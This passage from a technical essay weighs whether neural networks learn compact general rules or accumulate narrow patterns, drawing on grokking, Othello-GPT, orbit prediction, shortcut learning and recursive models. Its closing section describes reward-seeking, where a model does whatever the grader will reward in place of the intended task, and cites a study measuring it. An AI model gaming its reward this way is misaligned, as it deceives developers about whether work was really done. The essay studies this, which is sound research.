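| Epoch AI | Pretraining and post-training | 10 (2–50) |
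| MIRI | Pretraining and post-training, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

The figure for Patel and Han is their total of 44 spread evenly over six years. Much of the disagreement in the table comes from what each estimate includes. Only the two highest estimates include post-training.

### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) measured this contribution in the same units. It fitted a curve from pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a model of the same family that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. The estimate was about 9 times as much on a set of difficult science questions. Across several models and tests it was around 10 times, but ranged from 1 to 100. The reasoning models had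 probably used less than 20% more training compute.

Roughly half of the effect came from reinforcement learning and half from longer answers. Epoch AI could separate the two because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3. Extended reasoning made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so the gain from longer answers requires extra computation every time the model uses it. The split depends on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

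Capability trends provide a second estimate. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Over two years, the difference is 16 points, or nearly three years of progress at the slower rate. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for only part of this difference, because developers also improved their data and pretraining during this period.

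Comparing companies helps with this problem. As nostalgebraist observed, OpenAI's trend broke in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. An industry-wide change, such as cheaper chips, should have affected both at about the same time. His explanation, large-scale reinforcement learning, could have taken effect at each company at a different time.

Others attribute Anthropic's break mainly to AI helping with the company's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. nostalgebraist objects that nobody needed this explanation for OpenAI's similar break a year earlier, when coding agents were much weaker. If reinforcement learning and AI assistance had each doubled the pace, progress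 should now be four times as fast as it was originally, but each company's pace has doubled only once.

The objection is reasonable but not decisive. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet early in 2025, so it was already using reinforcement learning for reasoning well before its trend broke. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore requires that the amount of this training, not just its introduction, made the difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version. The assessment acknowledges that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests another interpretation, in which Anthropic's larger Mythos models caused a one-time jump, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep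 as before.

These explanations overlap. An AI agent that speeds up research does so by helping to find better data, recipes or reinforcement-learning tasks, so its contribution would be counted under those headings. The comparison between companies supports a large effect from reinforcement learning in 2024, but it is much less clear how much of the 2025 break reinforcement learning caused.

### Ideas in the method, the data and the network

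A large gain in compute efficiency is not evidence that a network has found compact rules. The gain from correcting the balance of parameters and data, for example, came from a compact formula that researchers used to plan training, not from a rule the network learned.

Gains from better data are harder to interpret, because data can help in two different ways. A developer who wants a model to add could include textbooks that explain carrying and work through examples column by column. The network would then only have to learn an abstraction that the people who wrote the books had already worked out. Or the developer could include many more sums like those in the test. Either dataset could raise the score on a test of two-digit sums by 12 points, but only the textbooks would be likely to help with six-digit sums.

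Millidge thinks developers have mostly done the second. He says they use "high-quality data" to mean data close to the tasks they care about, and to the benchmarks. His example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 with almost the same design and training procedure as Llama 2, released two years earlier. Qwen3 is far better at mathematics and code, having trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares it to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. He also sees a return to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which specialists supplied knowledge for programmers to write into software. Specialists now supply worked examples for training instead, at a cost of billions of dollars. This would be a less direct way of building in human knowledge, a practice Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson".

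Patel and Han's experiment cannot rule this out. A classifier that selects text for improving performance will tend to favour text that resembles the tests used to measure performance. If those tests are similar to the ones in OLMES, some of the factor of 12.0 comes from making the training data more like the test.

The independence of data and recipes is slightly more informative. If newer recipes had made networks better at finding general rules, and newer datasets had contained more of the structure needed to learn them, the two together should have added more than the sum of their separate effects. Any such interaction must fall within the 12% of variance that the simple model left unexplained, which also includes noise. There is therefore little sign of an interaction, though it might not appear in networks this small answering easy questions.

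The gains from reasoning vary by subject, and both accounts can explain why. Epoch AI found almost no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. Reasoning models gained a lot in competition mathematics, but little in writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Developers have concentrated reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, so the pattern could come from practice on many such tasks. It could also come from a general habit of checking each step. AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open questions, is an exception that supports the second explanation. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on it, although GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and had probably used more compute.

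Researchers could learn more by repeating Patel and Han's experiment with tests at different distances from the training data. If the newer datasets help mainly because they are closer to the benchmarks, their gain should shrink on unrelated tests and could even fall below 1. Millidge expects this for some subjects, and guesses that Llama 2 would easily beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. If models learn general rules from the newer datasets, much of the gain should remain on problems that resemble neither the old data nor the new.

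## Whether networks form compact rules inside

Test scores and loss figures don't show how a network gets from its input to its output. Researchers who study this directly rely on two kinds of evidence, decoding and intervention. In decoding, they try to read a quantity off the network's internal values, often with a small trained model called a probe. Success shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. To show that part of the network causes a behaviour, researchers must intervene by altering or deleting that part and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

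### Grokking

The clearest case of conceptual compression comes from very small networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 70 + 60 gives 17. It trained repeatedly on the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and soon got every training sum right while doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the withheld sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

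By the end, the network was adding by rotation. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a clock face. To add a and b, turn the hand a steps and then b more, and going past the top takes care of the remainder. The network does this in three stages:

1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wₖa and wₖb, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called a frequency.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb), and a similar one for the sine.
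3. It gives every possible answer c the score Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) and favours the answer with the highest score.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the correct answer scores highest at every frequency. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Any one of them would identify the correct answer, but only by a tiny margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. If all five count equally, that wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the correct one scores 5.

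Decoding the network suggested this explanation, because 433 of the 512 neurons in its main processing layer closely followed a pattern with a single frequency. Interventions then confirmed it. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, whereas deleting everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Removing the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

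Nanda and colleagues also found that the rule grew stronger gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on withheld sums stayed low. Accuracy then rose suddenly as training removed the memorised answers.

### Why training replaces the memorised answers

A network that already gets every training sum right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way by adding a penalty for large weights:

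total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore favours whichever mechanism produces the most confidence for a given size of weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call such a mechanism efficient in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. The size of the weights needed to memorise the data grows with the dataset, as description length did in the earlier comparison, but the size needed for a general rule does not. Above a critical dataset size, the rule is therefore more efficient. The network still memorises first because it learns to do so faster, and then training shifts weight from memorisation to the rule.

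The team tested the theory's predictions. As the dataset grew, networks that memorised random answers needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but networks that used the trigonometric rule did not. The theory also implied that generalisation should be reversible. The team trained networks on all the sums until they had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. This critical size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Near it, memorisation and the rule should be evenly matched, and at least 6 of 200 runs there ended with only partial generalisation, including one that got 83% of withheld sums right.

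These experiments are good evidence that the amount of data determines whether a network keeps the rule. Weight decay may not be the only cause, because other researchers have observed slower grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm itself also tends towards efficient solutions.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tested whether the network becomes simpler. They rounded its weights and simplified its weight matrices as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with a file-compression program. The compressed size rose while the network memorised and fell as it began to generalise. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint stayed complex and never generalised. Compressing the raw weights would have missed most of this, because raw weights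 contain a lot of random detail left over from the start of training.

The timing fits the compression account well, but the constraint changed both complexity and generalisation, so the experiment doesn't prove that one caused the other. Even the simplest networks, which generalised perfectly, had descriptions too long for the Occam bound to guarantee anything with so few training examples.

### From modular addition to language models

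Grokking also occurs with image inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both the delay and the trigonometric solution in an image-generating model that did modular addition with pictures of numbers. But networks can learn different solutions to the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that simple one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for this task, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings also changed the mechanism.

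Some networks never find a general solution. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer with about 10 million parameters trained on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million steps. It correctly answered about 98% of problems of the kinds it had trained on and none of the kinds held out.

A language model is also trained on most of its text about once, whereas the modular-addition network was trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times. This repetition on a small dataset may cause the delay in grokking. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, performance on training and withheld sums improved together. A language model could therefore learn a rule without a noticeable delay.

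A more serious difference is that modular addition has few solutions between memorising the sums and learning a perfect rule. Varma and colleagues say their explanation of the sharp transition depends on this gap. Language has many intermediate solutions, such as the rough rules for addition described earlier, and training might stop at one of them. Grokking experiments also do not test a model on unfamiliar kinds of data. The withheld sums come from the same table as the training sums, and the network's rule works only for remainders after division by 113.

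### A board inside a network

Othello-GPT shows that a network can represent a useful concept without computing it by a compact rule. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move flips any line of the opponent's discs caught between the new disc and another of the player's own. The training data contained only lists of moves, without board positions.

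The team could nevertheless use probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal values. When the researchers altered those values to change a disc's colour, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves. Later work by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a simpler probe worked well if it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

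A single rule about trapped lines is enough to update the board anywhere. In a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Rager argued that the network instead uses a bag of heuristics, meaning many separate rules for local patterns of squares. These findings are compatible, because the board compresses many different sequences of moves, but the network may need many narrow rules to compute the board.

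Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such networks use the board when they learn something new. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on 100 examples. A network that bases its answers on the board should give the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of an untrained one. It was also worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart.

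On more natural tasks, however, the earlier training helped a lot. For example, it raised the transformer's accuracy at identifying which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%. So the transformer had learned something useful about the board, even if it didn't treat the board as a single unit.

When the team trained a network to output the full board, it often got some squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. Networks also tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. These results suggest that the networks kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting the next move and lost some of the others, which is still compression, but for a narrower purpose than understanding the game.

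### Two paths to one sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, does arithmetic with a similar mixture of shared parts and narrow rules. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how it adds 36 and 59. They approximated its computation with a large set of features, each responding to a recognisable pattern, and followed how these features influence one another.

The model used parallel paths. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. Another worked out the exact last digit, 5, using a feature for sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. The model did not add column by column and carry, although it described that method when asked how it had done the sum.

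The second path resembles the last-digit table in the earlier comparison of description lengths. The model also uses this path in several contexts. The team found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that contained no written sum, such as a journal citation whose year depends on the volume number.

The researchers tested parts of their explanation by suppressing or replacing features and checking the effect on the output, which gives causal evidence for those features. The full diagram is less certain because it comes from an approximation that leaves out some of what the model does. Krakauer and colleagues count compressed internal representations as a sign of emergence, and they see evidence against emergence in Anthropic's description of the "massive complexity underlying the model's responses even in relatively simple contexts". The last-digit feature suggests that compact parts can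 exist within that complexity.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to many other kinds of motion. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of positions in solar systems with up to ten planets, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data.

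The team then trained the network further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to learn to predict the force. The researchers gave their network the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, but its predictions for the other points were poor.

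In a larger test, the network trained on forces from thousands of solar systems. The team then used a program to search for a formula that summarised the network's predictions in each of five sets of new cases. The program found a different formula each time, as if the network had a separate law for each set, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, so distance had no effect.

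For comparison, the researchers tried a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar known cases. The formula-finding program recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five sets. This shows that the task was possible, but it also limits what we can conclude from the network's failure, because the simple method doesn't contain Newton's law either. It succeeds because it receives the right quantities. The network seems not to have kept those quantities in a form that further training could easily use. The researchers inferred this from the network's behaviour after retraining rather than by examining its internal computation.

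The researchers also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions in an orbit and ten of the 450 force values, and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor. Such models can state Newton's law, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so they may not have recognised that the law applied.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure partly to how it received positions. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. Even after training, a probe could recover only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clusters. A network can hardly learn how force depends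 on distance if it doesn't represent distance accurately.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with noise added so the networks learned to cope with small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

| Past positions available | Variation in force a probe recovers | Variation in the ellipse's properties a probe recovers |
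|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

When given a long history of positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done, but when given only two positions, it computed something very close to Newton's force. Both rules are compact, since a few numbers describe an ellipse, but Newton's law applies to far more situations. The ellipse-fitting network predicted orbits more accurately because the longer history made it less sensitive to noise. A network with lower loss can therefore have learned the less general of two compact rules.

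The researchers supplied much of the insight themselves. Newton's law needs only the planet's current and previous positions, so a network limited to these two is all but forced to compute the planet's acceleration. Their simulations also kept the sun's mass constant, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The evidence comes only from decoding. A probe recovered about 90% of the variation even in the quantities each network seemed not to rely on, so a good probe score alone doesn't show what a network uses. The researchers suggest that only the Newtonian network would work in radically different situations, but they did not test this.

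### The same picture, drawn differently

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue more generally against the idea that scale produces good internal concepts. They suspect that ordinary training leads to fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network has several separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if changing one thing also changes unrelated things. They compare such representations to messy software in which programmers have copied the same procedure into many places.

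Their main example is a picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the colour there, so running it on every point produces an image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers gave a second network an equivalent structure and random starting weights, then used ordinary training to make it reproduce the skull, and the two images look identical.

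The networks were very different inside. Because the only inputs are points in the image, the researchers could draw what each neuron computes as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and features such as the eyes and mouth had separate neurons. The trained network's neurons formed a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

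The team then changed individual weights. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the whole image. This shows that the two networks produce the skull by different means, and that only the bred one could easily be adapted to draw a related face.

The example shows that correct output doesn't guarantee compact internal concepts, but it is weaker evidence about how often large models lack them. The trained network had to reproduce one image and was trained on every point in it, so nothing rewarded it for learning about faces in general. People shaped the bred network by selecting small changes over a long period, which would favour networks that vary in meaningful ways. A language model trains on many related texts, so its training does more to reward reusing what it learns.

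Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the language model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but gave 10 instead of 9 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-3 may have had separate ways of adding different kinds of object, or it may have had one way of adding and misread the numbers when they came with animals. The researchers did not trace the computation, so it is unclear from the answers which explanation is right.

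### Sharing and fragmentation in larger models

Such errors become rarer as models grow, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the fractures may remain. A model with enough separate mechanisms could answer correctly in every familiar case. Researchers therefore have to look inside larger models to see whether they use the same mechanism for related cases more often than smaller ones do.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, at successive points in its training. Each layer of the model sends its input to a few of many specialised parts, called experts, and the sequence of experts chosen is the input's path. As training continued, the paths for different texts became more alike, even for texts on which the loss had stopped falling. Benchmark scores improved during the same period, at different times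 for different subjects. The model may have been learning to process similar texts in shared ways rather than separately.

The evidence is correlational, however, so similar paths could accompany better performance without causing it. The study also counts a text as memorised once its loss is low and stable. Since the model sees most texts only once, a text can count as memorised before the model has trained on it, and many researchers would call that generalisation. The result comes from training one model for longer, so it doesn't show what happens as models get bigger.

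The Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) predicts that the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models grow. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested this similarity by comparing how a range of models with downloadable weights arrange the same sentences internally. The broad layouts were very similar, but which sentences were close neighbours varied more between models. The results also depended on which sentences the researchers used. Even identical layouts would not show that the models had compact rules, because two bags of heuristics built from similar text could arrange sentences in the same way.

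*Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to the work on fractured representations, is more optimistic about current language models. It cites evidence that their internal values for some topics lie on simple curves or surfaces, much as the modular-addition network places numbers on circles, and takes this as a sign of good representations. It also found that training can produce patterns more like those of the bred networks when it encourages regular internal activity as well as correct output. But it agrees that combining many heuristics might hide fractures in a modern model.

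Finding a simple curve in a model's internal values doesn't show that the model uses it. To find out whether a model has one concept of addition, researchers could disable the mechanism it uses to add pencils and see whether it can still add chickens. If both abilities fail while unrelated ones survive, the model uses a shared mechanism. If only pencil addition fails, the model has learned to add in at least two separate ways.

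## What each explanation predicts when the data change

Studying a network's internals is slow, and each study covers only a few behaviours. Researchers can also test for shared rules by giving a network data unlike its training data and seeing where it fails. The explanations predict different failures, and their predictions depend on what has changed in the data.

### Kinds of distribution shift

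Take a network that has trained on sums of numbers from 0 to 999. Its data in use could differ in at least five ways:

1. Changed frequencies: sums with several carries were rare in training and are common in use.
2. A broken accidental correlation: every large sum in training ended in a full stop, but in use the punctuation varies at random.
3. Larger or longer inputs: the numbers have four digits.
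4. New combinations of known parts: the network has learned to add and to double, and now has to double a sum.
5. New tasks: users ask it to subtract.

A data source is a joint distribution over inputs x and correct outputs y, which splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The factor p(x) gives the frequency of each input, and p(y | x) gives the correct output for it. If only p(x) changes, a rule that was right for every possible input stays right. If p(y | x) changes, the same input needs a different output, and even a perfect rule for the old relation fails. For example, 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock instead of 14, and no network could reliably answer 2 unless something in the input indicated the clock. A prompt can mention the clock, which makes the question a new input with its own fixed answer. For a language model, many new tasks are therefore changes in p(x).

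The broken correlation is a less obvious case. The sum of two numbers never depended on the punctuation, so p(y | x) stays the same when x includes both the numbers and the full stop. But the relation between the full stop and the answer has changed, so a network that relies only on the full stop will fail, while one that adds the numbers will still be correct.

Changed frequencies are the mildest of the five. If p(y | x) stays the same and no input becomes more than R times as common as before, each mistake counts at most R times as heavily, so

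error after the shift ≤ R × error before the shift

If R is 5, a network that was wrong on 1% of cases can be wrong on at most 5%. Four-digit numbers never occurred in training, so R is infinite for them and the inequality puts no limit on the error rate.

### Deriving the predictions

In the simplest version of the accumulation account, a network gets a case right only if the training data contained another case with the same pattern. If the pattern makes up a fraction q of the data, the chance that it appears at least once among n random examples is

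1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−qn)

For a pattern that makes up one case in a million, the chance that it appears at least once in the training data is about 10% with 100,000 examples, 63% with a million and almost 100% with ten million. For a pattern that never occurs, the chance is zero however many examples there are. Real networks usually need many examples of a pattern, but the prediction is similar. Their success should depend on how often similar cases appeared in training, so more data should help them learn rarer patterns but not absent ones.

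A network that adds by carrying doesn't depend on q in this way. The conceptual compression account therefore predicts that the network will succeed on sums of sizes it hasn't seen, and that wording won't matter, so "add 48 to 37" and "37 chickens and 48 more" should be equally easy. Even rare errors add up, though. If the network gets each column right 99.9% of the time, it gets 99.7% of three-column sums right and about 90% of hundred-column ones. Accuracy should therefore fall slowly as the number of steps grows, instead of dropping sharply at the edge of the training range.

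If scale causes compression, small models should behave in the first way and large models in the second.

| What changes | Accumulation | Conceptual compression | Scale causes compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Accuracy falls if rare cases become common | Little effect | Small models get worse, large ones hardly change |
| An accidental correlation | Accuracy falls wherever the stored patterns include the accidental clue | Little effect, unless the compact rule relies on the clue | Larger models rely on the clue less, if their data contain exceptions |
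| Size or length | Sharp fall beyond the training range | Slow decline with the number of steps | Small models fail just outside the range, large ones succeed far outside it |
| Combination of parts | Success only on combinations close to familiar ones | Success if the network knows the parts and how to combine them | Familiar combinations matter less as models grow |
| Task | Success tracks resemblance to training tasks | Success wherever a known rule applies | Large models reuse rules on tasks where small ones fail |
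| Wording | Unusual wording lowers accuracy | Little effect | Sensitivity to wording fades with size |

A single model's score cannot distinguish all three explanations. A better test would plot accuracy against how often similar cases appear in the training data, with one curve for each model size. Under accumulation, accuracy on rarer cases should rise as models grow, but it should still drop to zero where there are no similar cases. If scale causes compression, the curve should flatten as models grow.

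### A compact rule that fits every sum and is wrong

Suppose the network now has to add 1,234 and 5,678. A memorised list has no entry for this pair. The last-digit table shows that 4 + 8 ends in 2, so it gives the correct last digit but no others. Adding column by column, with carrying, gives the right answer, 6,912.

Another compact rule is addition modulo 2,000, which adds the numbers, divides by 2,000 and keeps the remainder. The largest sum in the training range is 999 + 999 = 1,998, so the rule agrees with ordinary addition on all million pairs in that range. For 1,234 and 5,678 it gives 912. Like the list, it gets every sum of two four-digit numbers wrong, because those sums are all at least 2,000.

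No test on held-out sums below 1,000 can distinguish the modular rule from the true one. The Occam bound is also nearly the same for both. If the modular rule's program is seven characters (56 bits) longer, then 100,000 error-free examples limit its error on new sums from the same range to 1.43%, compared with 1.39% for the true rule. Both bounds are correct. Compression rules out the list, but it does not guarantee generalisation beyond that range.

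More sums from the same range would not rule out the modular rule, but the single example 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 would, because the modular rule gives 0. But if the network then trained on every pair of numbers up to 9,999, addition modulo 20,000 would still fit. More varied data eliminate more wrong rules, though any finite range leaves some.

A learner that chose the shortest program would pick true addition here, since "a+b" is shorter than "(a+b)%2000". But which program is shorter depends on the programming language. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied placed numbers around a circle, so wrapping round is simple for such a network, while ordinary addition might need extra machinery. Whether a compact rule extends beyond the training data therefore depends on whether the rule that is simple for the network is also true of the world.

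The errors can show which kind of failure occurred. The modular rule always gets the last three digits right and falls short by a multiple of 2,000. A network without any rule would make less regular mistakes. Poor performance on unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence for accumulation until someone checks whether the errors follow a rule.

### Shortcuts and simplicity bias

The wrong rule can also be shorter than the right one, and then a preference for short descriptions favours the wrong rule. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reviewed many such shortcuts in neural networks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a well-known example from a computer game. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which is simpler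 than recognising a coin and going to it.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on simple rules. Harshay Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 how strong it can be. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the combined image, but the networks relied on the digit alone. When the researchers shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to chance even though the photographs still matched the labels.

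*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples showing that more data fix some of these failures but not others. In one, a learner must accept strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so listing those two can be shorter than stating the rule. The list then wrongly rejects 000111. If the training strings were longer, the list would have to grow, and the rule would become the shorter description.

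The other example uses diagrams of points joined by lines. In the positive cases, two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring, and in the negative cases they lie on separate rings. The rule "are the marked points connected?" fits every case and is simpler than measuring the distance between them, but it fails when the two points are neighbours on the same ring. A million more diagrams of the same two kinds would not expose the mistake. Branwen's argument that a procedure eventually beats a table does not rule out this shortcut, because the shortcut is also a short procedure and doesn't grow with the data.

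Exceptions to a shortcut do help protect against learning it. Suppose the true rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, and recording the right answer for each exception takes 20 bits. The true rule then gives the shorter description once there are more than 50 exceptions. If one case in 10,000 is an exception, reaching that number takes about 500,000 examples. Larger and more varied datasets contain more exceptions, so scale can favour the true rule. But a larger network can also detect subtler shortcuts, as in Millidge's example of a programming error that leaks later tokens.

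### Removing the shortcut from view

Another remedy is to hide irrelevant information from the network. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes all its intermediate steps into one text and can read all of it at every step. The recursive models that Yang and colleagues study start a new text for each subproblem, solve it with the same network, and pass back only the answer. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, such a model solves double(2) in one text and returns 4, squares the 4 in another and returns 6, then adds 1 to get 7.

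When new problems come from the same source as the training problems, hiding the rest of the text should make little difference. The paper proves that a chain-of-thought transformer can identify the current subproblem and imitate any recursive transformer, using a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. The description of the rule and the Occam bound therefore each grow by only about a constant factor. The proof shows what an idealised transformer can represent, which may differ from what training finds.

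Being able to read the full text can be a disadvantage under distribution shift. Let x be the full text so far and Π(x) the part that belongs to the current subproblem, and assume that the correct next token depends only on Π(x). Suppose a rule f reads the full text, fits all the training data, and is strictly shorter than any fitting rule that reads only Π(x). Then, by the theorem, there is at least one familiar subproblem for which f gives the right output when the subproblem appears inside its original text and the wrong output when it appears alone.

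The proof is by contradiction. If f gave the right output for every such subproblem alone, then applying f to Π(x) instead of x would still fit all the training data. This rule would read only the subproblem and be no longer than f, but the theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

The theorem applies only when the answer to a subproblem does not depend on what surrounds it, which is true in arithmetic but often not true of the meaning of a sentence. It also assumes that there is a shorter rule that uses the surroundings, which is impossible if the training data already include every subproblem on its own. The theorem guarantees one failure but does not show how common failures are. A real network may not learn the shortest rule, so the researchers tested what training does in practice.

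They trained the same six-layer transformer in both ways on arithmetic expressions with answers modulo 10. The full worked solutions in training were at most 595 tokens long. They then tested both versions on longer ones.

| Length of solution, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
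| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The chain-of-thought model soon did no better than chance, which is 10% when guessing evenly among ten digits. Its accuracy also declined steadily when the expressions were nested more deeply than in training.

To find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version, an intermediate value in the working always equalled the final answer. In another, the answer depended on whether it appeared at an odd or even position in the text. Across six such set-ups, the chain-of-thought model got at least 99.7% of answers right while the shortcut held. When the researchers broke the link, it got between 0.3% and 14.7% right, and in 70% to 99% of cases it gave the answer the shortcut indicated. The recursive model, which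 had no access to the shortcuts, got between 86.0% and 99.7% right.

These failures come from compression to the wrong rule. Copying one value replaces a series of calculations, and it works on any new problem where the clue holds. The accumulation account would also have predicted poor results on the altered problems, but not errors that follow the clue so consistently.

The recursive model's success is less informative about what it had learned. The guarantee for such models covers only subproblems they met in training, and accuracy fell most on the longest solutions, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. A network that had memorised the answers to familiar subproblems and knew how to combine them could do about as well, so success on new combinations doesn't show that a network has a compact rule for each part.

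The researchers also supplied the division into subproblems. They call the need for such restrictions a bitter lesson, in deliberate contrast to Sutton's. However, they used small networks and a single artificial task, so they didn't test whether larger networks trained on more varied data would find the general rule unaided.

### General strategies that nobody wanted

Varied training should discourage shortcuts, because a clue that works in one setting fails in another. In reinforcement learning, developers can vary the environments, which are the tasks and the programs that score them. But a strategy the developers don't want may still work in all of them. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whether or not it is the intended task. The model's behaviour matches what the developers intended as long as the grader rewards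 the right things, but may differ when it doesn't.

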